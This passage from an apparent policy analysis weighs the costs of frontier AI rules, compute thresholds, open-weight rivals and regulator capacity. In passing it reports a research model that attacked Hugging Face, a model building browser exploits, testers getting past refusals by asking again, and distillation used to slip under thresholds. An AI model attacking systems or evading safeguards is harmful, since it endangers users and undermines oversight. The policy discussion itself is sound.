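The best-known European figure is much larger, but it concerns different rules. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, that also predicted AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. The researchers whose data the report used objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They had estimated that compliance could add 17 percent to the cost of an AI system, but only if the system was high-risk and the company did not already meet any of the requirements. They expected about a tenth of systems to be high-risk,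 but the report appeared to apply the 17 percent to all AI investment. Counting only high-risk systems would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion, and allowing for precautions that companies already take would reduce it further.

CEPS was defending its own study, which the European Commission had paid for, but its correction is convincing on this point. The Commission also argued that companies already had to make their systems accurate to sell them. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if this were true, it would undermine the need for the law, and he had a point. If everyone already follows a rule, it adds no cost, but its only effect is to stop a company from quietly abandoning the practice later.

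AI could make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI agents to run many of the required tests, compile reports and watch for incidents. They generally take opposite sides on AI regulation, but both like an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work for less than a set price. Such a trigger would suit a reporting duty well, but it is riskier for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, because models could become dangerous before they became good at compliance.

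### A year of audits against a month of delay

Suppose a developer has spent $10 billion on AI over 36 months and taken in $5 billion, which puts it roughly at the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties. Suppose it also spends $20 million a year on audits and the staff who deal with the auditors. That figure is deliberately high. Brundage and colleagues expect even their most demanding audit to cost several million dollars a year, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the Illinois audit "relatively modest".

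If a rule also delayed the developer's new model by a month, customers would probably keep using the old one, and the company would lose only the extra sales that the new model would have brought, assumed here to be 20 percent of revenue. It would lose the full month's revenue only if it had nothing else to sell. The table repeats the calculation for a developer one hundredth the size.

| | Large developer | Developer one hundredth the size |
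|---|---|---|
| AI spending per year | $3.3 billion | $33 million |
| Revenue per year | $1.7 billion | $17 million |
| $20 million in audits, as a share of AI spending | 0.6 percent | 60 percent |
| One-month delay, if all sales stop | $139 million | $1.4 million |
| One-month delay, if it loses 20 percent of sales | $28 million | $280,000 |
| Larger cost | Delay | Audits, if the law required them |

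For the large developer, one delayed release costs more than a year of audits, even under the milder assumption. The gap grows with revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose about $333 million, nearly 17 times the cost of the audits.

The same audits would be ruinous for a small developer. But a basic audit, at $300,000 to $600,000, would take only 1 to 2 percent of its spending, about as much as it would lose in sales from a month's delay. A start-up with a single product might have nothing to sell during that month and would still have to cover nearly $3 million in expenses. The FRONTIER Act would not require a small developer to have an audit, because the duty applies only to developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months.

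So the objection about cost applies much more strongly to a release gate than to an audit. The Illinois audit, for example, follows a yearly schedule whether or not a release is due. If ten large developers each paid $20 million, the total would be $200 million a year. That expense is worthwhile if the audits cut the yearly probability of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier break-even calculation by 0.002 percentage points. It is also just under the threshold at which federal budget analysts count a mandate on private companies as costly. *H.R. 8283, as ordered reported by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs* (2026), the budget office's estimate for an unrelated bill, gives that threshold as $214 million a year.

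The developer's lost revenue is only a rough guide to what society loses from a delay. If customers buy from a rival in the meantime, the rival gains most of what the developer loses. But a model can be worth far more to its users than they pay for it, and the extra value they lose during a delay wouldn't appear in anyone's accounts.

### What slower drug approval cost

Drug regulation provides the best evidence on how delay affects the public. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues later used drug sales to estimate that getting medicines to patients sooner was worth the equivalent of well over 100,000 years of life, and perhaps as many as 310,000. They estimated that drugs that reached the market in this period and were later withdrawn for safety reasons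 caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life, even on extreme assumptions.

The estimate supports the critics of slow approval, though it infers health gains from sales. It also compares a fast regulator with a slow one, so it cannot show that patients would be better off with no regulator. Faster review also carried risks. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times.

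A month's delay usually matters less for an AI model than for a drug. A patient with an untreatable disease may have no alternative, while someone waiting for a new model can generally use the previous one or a competitor's. But models go out of date much faster. A patent can protect a drug for years, whereas developers were releasing major models about every 110 days in 2025. A 30-day wait would therefore take up more than a quarter of a model's time as its maker's newest product. As the 1992 law suggests, one cheap way to shorten the wait is to make developers pay for enough reviewers and hold the reviewers to a deadline.

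### Products that nobody builds

A company with a limited research budget gives up one project to pay for another. The Cato Institute's *Opportunity costs state local AI regulation* argues that the long-run cost of AI rules is the products and innovations they prevent. This may be the largest of the four costs, but it is the hardest to estimate because advocates on either side can imagine whatever missing products suit their argument.

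Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied the effects of the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018, by following 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they had been getting from apps. That estimate does not include the value of better privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

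This is a serious warning about rules that apply to everyone. Many app makers were tiny, and leaving cost them less than complying. A frontier developer that has spent billions on a model is very unlikely to abandon it over a few million dollars in audit fees. The app makers' closest counterparts in AI are the thousands of companies that build products on someone else's model, and New York's law does not count them as frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A release gate could still hurt them indirectly if it kept the best models from them.

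Rules can also make products too expensive to build, as critics say happened to nuclear power in the United States. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality-assurance requirements add 23 percent to the price of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 percent to the price of steel. Even if the materials are ordinary, the supplier has to document and test them to a nuclear standard. If safety rules added 23 percent to everything the large developer in the example spends on AI, the cost would be about $770 million a year, or 38 times its audit bill.

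But regulation explains only part of the rise in nuclear costs. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues used five decades of American data to trace how each part of a plant contributed to its cost. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers were also much less productive than the industry had expected.

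An AI developer that has built a secure test environment or a good monitoring system can reuse most of it for the next model, which should keep costs down. A nuclear power company, by contrast, has to pour certified concrete again for every reactor. The nuclear case is most relevant to rules that change while a project is under way. Repeating months of training to meet a new requirement would cost a developer far more than an auditor's fee.

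### Small companies and market concentration

Much of the cost of an audit is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. The clearest evidence comes from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 makes listed companies assess their own financial controls and have an outside auditor check them. The Government Accountability Office found that in 2004 the smallest listed companies, those worth $75 million or less, typically paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue. Companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents.

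Small companies might have paid proportionally more even without the new law. In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev accounted for this by comparing companies just above and just below the $75 million line, since those below could delay complying with section 404. He found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees and reduced the market value of small companies, but also made their reported earnings more cautious. Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the outside check in 2010.

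Some critics conclude that large AI companies support regulation because it hurts their rivals. A large company can spread the cost of an audit over billions in sales, and it may gain more than it pays if that cost keeps a start-up out of the market. OpenAI's record fits this account. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that it supports the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. The venture investor David Sacks makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", because it would treat models trained with more than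 10^25 operations as frontier models.

The privacy law shows that rules can concentrate a market. Garrett Johnson and colleagues tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising. In the week after the law took effect, the sites cut their use of these companies by 15 percent for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small companies, which raised market concentration by 17 percent and particularly benefited Google and Facebook. Overall, the effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted longer in advertising.

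Supporters of frontier rules reply that high thresholds exempt small developers. The advocates who sponsored SB 53 told the legislature that the bill would not burden smaller companies. That is nearly right, since a smaller company has duties only if it trains a frontier model, and those duties are light. Sacks's objection is strong against a threshold based on computing power alone, because computing gets cheaper every year, but it is much weaker if the law also sets a minimum in dollars. The FRONTIER Act sets such a minimum for its audits, and it would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

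The AI industry is also divided over the rules. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, two large trade groups, opposed SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes "ferocious opposition" to New York's law from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists. NetChoice, another industry group, told the Washington Examiner that audits in a draft federal bill could expose trade secrets. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that state AI laws burden small developers, but a16z is a venture capital firm with its own interest in the matter, since it makes money when young companies grow quickly.

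Who would pay matters more than OpenAI's motives. A rule that binds OpenAI, Google and Anthropic equally does not protect any of them from the others. The companies most at risk are challengers just above a threshold. A start-up that had spent $1 billion and taken in $50 million over 36 months would be at the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's audit duty. A $1 million audit would be 0.3 percent of its yearly AI spending but 6 percent of its yearly revenue. Investors who had already put in $1 billion would probably cover that, but they might hesitate over a release gate that could delay the company's only product.

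Small companies suffer more from rules on the use of AI, which often have no such thresholds. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Tanenblatt, 2026) cites PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle company that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and paid more than $344,000 per project before it closed. This is an anecdote from a law firm that advises clients on regulation, and none of the frontier laws would have applied to PerceptIn.

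### The cost of having no controls

Advocates argue that doing nothing is also expensive, even apart from the direct damage of a catastrophe. After a disaster, people might stop trusting AI products that are safe, and frightened lawmakers might pass much harsher rules than those proposed now.

Nuclear power again provides an example. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which made electricity more expensive. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less in winter, causing at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 large cities by 2014. They concluded that the shutdown killed more people than the accident.

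AI companies have already been through a mild version of this. OpenAI suspended part of its training after the Hugging Face breach, and an improvised government order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A longer halt would cost far more than audits do. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would lose $4 billion if a year-long ban on new models cost it 20 percent of its sales. Spending $20 million a year on audits would then pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a ban by half a percentage point.

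A company might not spend money on precautions voluntarily, because a rival's accident could lead to a ban even if the company had taken them. Each company would pay the full cost of its own precautions but share the benefit with every competitor, which is a reason to make them compulsory.

The nuclear example also poses a problem for advocates. Fukushima was a licensed plant in a country with a nuclear regulator, but this prevented neither the accident nor the reaction to it. Controls on AI would save the industry from a crackdown only if they prevented the disaster, and the loss of trust could be worse if an audit had approved the model beforehand.

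## Whether the controls would reach foreign, open-weight and unreleased models

A disaster could also come from a model that the controls never covered. Its developer might be in another country, might have published it for anyone to download, or might use it only inside the company.

### How a law decides whom to cover

Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Lawmakers therefore use the amount of computing in the training run as a stand-in for how dangerous the model is. Developers know that amount in advance, and more computing has generally produced more capable models.

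The FRONTIER Act, like the state laws, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The bill sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
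| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly audit; registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed organization at least every six months |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, whatever its developer earns. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. OpenAI's GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10^25 operations, falls between the European and American thresholds.

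### Why a training threshold misses some dangerous models

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, which would put it far below the American threshold even though it would be just as dangerous.

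Belfield expected thresholds to rise over time, so that they would keep covering only the few largest models. That makes sense if only the best model of the day is dangerous, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when it becomes cheap. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, officials must consider gains in efficiency when they review the threshold every two years, but they may only raise it, even though greater efficiency is mainly a reason to lower it.

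A developer can also get around the threshold through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities with less computing. Suppose the stronger model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and the new one took 3 × 10^25. The bill's definition counts only the computing that went into the new model, so that model would fall under the European rules but not the American ones.

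The threshold also doesn't count the computing used to run a model after training. If a model below the threshold succeeds at a hacking task in 10 percent of attempts, 20 independent attempts give it an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts work well for hacking because the attacker can easily tell which one succeeded.

Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for covering companies by their spending on AI research and development instead. A company's budget doesn't shrink when its training becomes more efficient, and accountants can check it. It also reflects everything the company does, including experiments that never become products. But a spending test misses a developer that copies others cheaply, and a foreign company may not disclose its accounts.

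The FRONTIER Act uses spending only to classify companies that have already crossed the computing threshold. A company that spent $20 billion but kept every training run just below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill. Lawmakers could close that gap by covering any company that meets either the spending or the computing threshold.

### Similar models from elsewhere

One objection to the controls is that national rules bind careful companies while others release similar models abroad. Better thresholds would not answer it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied this objection to the June dispute over Anthropic's models. He interpreted a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that governments no longer expect to keep powerful hacking tools from criminals.

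The strength of the objection depends on how quickly the others catch up. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it was about three months behind the best public closed models. A closed model had first reached the same score on a combined index 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

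The lag in hacking ability is longer. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI had earlier measured a lag of four to seven months for an older version of GLM, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

These figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached the same scores months earlier with unreleased models.

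Suppose a rule delays an American company's closed model, and foreign developers carry on as before.

| Lag without the rule | One-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three months (overall) | Closed model comes out two months before its open-weight equivalent | Open-weight equivalent comes out three months before the closed model |
| Six to seven months (hacking) | Closed model comes out five to six months earlier | They come out together, or the closed model is up to a month earlier |

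A one-month delay therefore keeps most of its value in either case. But if the lag is three months, then for the last three months of a six-month delay the public cannot use the version with filters and monitoring, while criminals can download a comparable model without them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could last up to 135 days before any renewal, which is longer than the overall lag but shorter than the lag in hacking.

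The table would change if foreign developers depend on copying American models. They can't copy a model until they can query it, so delaying the American release would delay theirs too. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of relying on this kind of copying, known as distillation. Moonshot says that the gains in its previous model, Kimi K3, came mainly from its own design. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) adds in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic strengthened its defenses against copying. This is decent evidence that Moonshot can make progress without copying, but it doesn't show how much longer the lag would be if nobody copied.

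### What a few months can buy

Supporters of controls reply that the most dangerous abilities appear first at a handful of companies. AISI says two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. A rule limited to those companies would still have covered each jump when it first happened.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. A release gate helps with this only if defenders get the model during the delay. They also need time to distribute the repairs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from repairs that had not yet reached users.

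How much harm the preparation prevents is uncertain. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued this autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his claim but says he is nervous about it. His evidence counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about what an April release would have done, because defenders had several months to prepare before GLM-5.3 appeared.

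Open release is also harder to correct than closed release, because the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open-weight models. One model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

The FRONTIER Act partly reflects the difference. It lists publishing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment and transparency report. But its definition of catastrophic risk is unclear about whether a risk still counts once a similar model is available. The definition excludes information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model, so a developer could not use that exclusion by pointing to a rival's open-weight model. Another clause, however, covers only help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and the developer might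 argue that the rival had made such help public.

### Conditions on chips and markets

The FRONTIER Act defines developers by whether they operate in interstate or foreign commerce, so a Chinese company that sells access to its model in the United States could be covered. Collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be harder. Governments would have more influence if they controlled something the company needed.

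Belfield proposes controlling access to advanced chips. A government could let domestic developers accumulate large numbers of them only if they accepted oversight, and only countries with a certified system of AI regulation could import them. He argues that this would be easier to enforce than nuclear controls in one respect, because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but those limits depend on the chip and the buyer, not on whether the buyer tests its models for safety.

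The evidence on how well this would work is mixed. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and only about 10 percent to China. That gives the United States a lot of bargaining power. Yet a Chinese company got within about three months of the best closed models despite China's shortage of computing capacity. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing.

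Governments could also make compliance a condition of access to customers. The EU's rules already apply to foreign companies that put their models on the European market. That condition matters to Moonshot, which sells access to Kimi as well as publishing the weights, but it gives governments little influence over a developer that earns nothing from its downloads.

A model that is free to download still needs hardware to run on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a model with roughly three trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take nearly 40 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most users would have to rent computing power. Governments could require the companies that rent it out to check their customers. Smaller models would escape this control, as would criminals who found a careless provider.

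Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think partial measures like these would fail. They expect light national regulation to lead to the open release of highly capable models, and they want governments to build the means to halt dangerous development everywhere. Uren starts from much the same fact as they do, that restricting one company or country doesn't contain a capability for long. That fact supports Uren's conclusion if the harm from open release is tolerable, and otherwise supports theirs.

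### China's rules and the race with the United States

China already has something close to a release gate. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for the model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. This resembles the engineering standards that some Americans want, but the questions mainly concern political content and discrimination, not weapons or loss of control. The 2023 rules also exempt models not offered to the public in China, including those a company uses only internally.

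Some Chinese companies have voluntarily taken precautions against misuse. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons, and *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company doing so. According to Maier, Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing it. These examples weaken the claim that foreign rivals would exploit American caution, although either company could stop taking such precautions.

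The best evidence that American rules could make the United States lose its lead is that the lead has become so short that a month is a large part of it. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model scored 55 on one widely used index when it launched in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53.

If each release has to wait a month for review but the company's researchers can work on the next model in the meantime, every release comes a month later than it would have, and the lead shrinks by one month in total. If the review stops their work, the delays add up. A company that releases a major model every 110 days would lose more than three months a year, and the whole lead would be gone within about a year. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against rules that repeatedly halt development, but only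 a weak one against audits that run alongside it.

OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026, and China did not take the lead. She Zongming describes the period as a bleak one for Chinese models, while OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagships in September and Google followed in October. This is only a rough test, and a long pause across the industry might have had a different result.

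### Models that never reach the public

A control applied at public release misses models built only for research, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. It also would not stop anyone from stealing a model still in testing. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop organized cybercriminals.

A check before release could also come too late if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a company builds a model that doubles the pace of its research and uses it internally for six months before seeking approval to release it. In that time, the company will have done a year's work and may already have a more dangerous successor. If officials then refused approval, they would keep the older model from the public but would not affect the research.

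The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use of models as well as public release. Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and regularly report the risks of doing so. Licensed assessors would have to examine internal use at very large developers. Unlike the state laws, the bill also treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours of recognizing it.

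But the revenue tests leave a gap. A company that raised $15 billion, spent it all on AI and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier because it had no revenue. Its main duty would be to report incidents. It would not need an audit, and it would not need a transparency report until it released something. The state laws have a similar gap because their heaviest duties also depend on revenue. A test based only on spending would close the gap.

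The bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which closely follows those in the state laws, also omits automated AI research. A model that only made researchers much faster would not meet the definition, so an assessor might have no clear grounds to object to it. Amodei's and ARI's proposals both cover automated research explicitly. The EU's position is less certain, because the AI Act mostly governs models on the European market, but its preamble states that the most advanced models should always be subject to the relevant duties.

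Belfield would eventually have regulators approve the largest training runs before they begin. This would cover models that never reach the public, but officials would have to judge a model that did not exist yet. If the check came after training but before the developer's staff started using the model, officials could test it before it had sped up any research.

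## Whether auditors and regulators would be capable and independent

Officials can test an unreleased model only if they employ people who know how. In the United States the job belongs to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware. That month its parent body, NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Every major American developer was then taking part voluntarily.

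### What the official testers have to work with

CAISI has little money for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year. The think tank IFP counts about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. IFP estimates that even a minimal center that ran basic evaluations and wrote baseline standards would need $26 million a year. Representative Obernolte, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. FedScoop (2026) also reported that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources".

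No reliable public count of CAISI's staff exists, but its budget limits how many people it can hire. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gives roughly $1 million a year as the going rate for a high-quality AI engineer. At that rate, a $10 million budget would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computing. Government salaries are far lower, so CAISI can employ more than ten people, but only those willing to work for much less than the going rate.

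The British and European bodies publish more about themselves. The UK's AISI lists its budget and technical staff on its website, and the European Commission published a headcount for its AI Office in 2025.

| Body | Resources | Can it make a developer hand over a model? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | No |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | No |
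| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | The Commission can, since August 2026 |

AISI is probably the most experienced of the three. It said in late 2025 that it had tested more than 30 advanced models, but it could not compel Anthropic to submit one when the company declined in September 2026. The AI Office has the legal power but less experience. Its staff includes people who work on research funding and industrial policy, and in 2025 it offered outside contractors about €9 million for help assessing dangerous capabilities.

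CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

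Such pressure could show in what the center publishes. In June Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test results, and ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped. The halt was not total, since NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. The list also includes evaluations of two other Chinese models. If CAISI now publishes results only for foreign models, the public learns less about American companies, which are the ones American law can most easily regulate.

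### What happens when the tester is late

A shortage of testers matters most when the law sets a deadline for testing. OpenAI's June blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but if CAISI did not finish on time, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that such a requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows.

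If five developers each released a major model every 110 days, they would release about 17 models a year. If CAISI had one team that needed 30 days for each model, it could test 12 a year, and the other five would reach the public untested. The real result would be worse because releases cluster, as they did in September and October 2026. If three models arrived together with a 30-day deadline, the team would finish one. A developer with something to hide could also choose to release in a busy month.

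More money would help. At $400,000 each, roughly the price of the outside investigation at OpenAI, 17 reviews would cost $6.8 million, or about two-thirds of CAISI's annual budget. Congress could also replace automatic permission at the deadline with a time-limited extension, as Khan suggests, which would give the testers more time without letting them hold a model forever. But an extension only helps with a temporary rush, because the backlog would return if 17 models kept arriving each year and the team could test only 12.

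Khan also warns that there would be a period with no working rules if Congress overrode the state laws before the federal tester, CAISI, could do its job. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had shown that it could meet its deadlines.

### A government agency

Khan makes a good case for having the government do the testing itself. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many products for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Officials also have access to classified information about weapons, and they do not depend on fees from the companies they test. She accepts that a mix of public and private testers might make sense if the number of models grew.

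Independent experts would be hard to hire because almost everyone who knows how to evaluate a frontier model has worked for a frontier developer and may want to again. They may go easy on a future employer or share the industry's assumptions. Over time an agency can come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. Waiting periods before staff can join a developer reduce this risk but make the job less attractive. Special hiring rules like those OpenAI proposes let an agency recruit faster, but they do not close the pay gap with developers.

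Thomas argues that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

### Licensed private verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, government-licensed private assessors would examine the largest developers. Private firms can pay market salaries, and several of them working in parallel might catch dangers that a single agency would miss. The government would have to oversee only the assessors.

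However, most of the firms do not exist yet. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that has yet to be created. Accounting firms know how to examine a company's controls but not a model's behavior, while most of the small groups that test models have never run a recurring statutory audit. Licensing does not remove the need for capable officials either. Someone at the Commerce Department would have to decide whether an assessor's methods were sound, which takes much the same expertise as doing the assessment.

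### An industry body under federal supervision

The third design copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers have to join and pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June under the name FARO. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a body and said he wanted it running before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, in which the new regulator would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Instead, the voluntary White House Accord followed in September.

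In Thomas's version, the body would work like this:

1. Every company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations must follow its rules. The supervising agency, which he would build out of CAISI, sets that threshold, so that large companies cannot draw the line to suit themselves.
2. Technical staff draft the rules, the board approves them, and the agency must approve them too. If the body fails to produce an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency can write its own.
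3. Separate enforcement staff audit developers from training onward and test models, including those for internal use only.
4. A developer can appeal a decision to the board, then to the agency and then to a federal court.
5. A charge on companies that sell computing power pays for everything, within limits set in the statute.

The board is his main defense against both capture and political control. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, as at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. A new independent member would need support from a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independent members. The agency could veto a candidate, but neither it nor the president could remove a member.

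Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but says that it never has and that it does not let civil servants earn $1 million. This is the best argument for his plan, though it depends more on how Congress usually acts than on any inherent advantage of private bodies.

FINRA's record is mixed. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor received warnings from at least five sources that certificates sold by the financier Allen Stanford might be fraudulent. Stanford's scheme, worth about $7 billion, lasted until 2009. A committee of FINRA's board found that examiners had not pursued the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates fell under their rules. The SEC, a government regulator, did no better. Its inspector general found that the agency's Texas office had suspected Stanford since 1997. An AI body could likewise fail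 to pursue warnings about a danger that falls just outside its list.

Courts also limit how quickly a private body can act. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC could review the decision. Thomas would have the agency decide whether to suspend models, so his plan would still need officials who could judge an emergency.

### California's two laws

Two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, start to build a market for private verifiers in California without requiring anyone to use one.

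SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result, and no developer has to hire one.

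Under an early draft of the law, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model, unless an injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the least demanding body. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome.

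AB 1405 covers a narrower activity, audits of the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering. An auditor has to disclose its methods and qualifications but does not have to pass an examination. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the main rules on independence:

- an auditor may not have an interest in the company that would impair its judgment, or review its own work;
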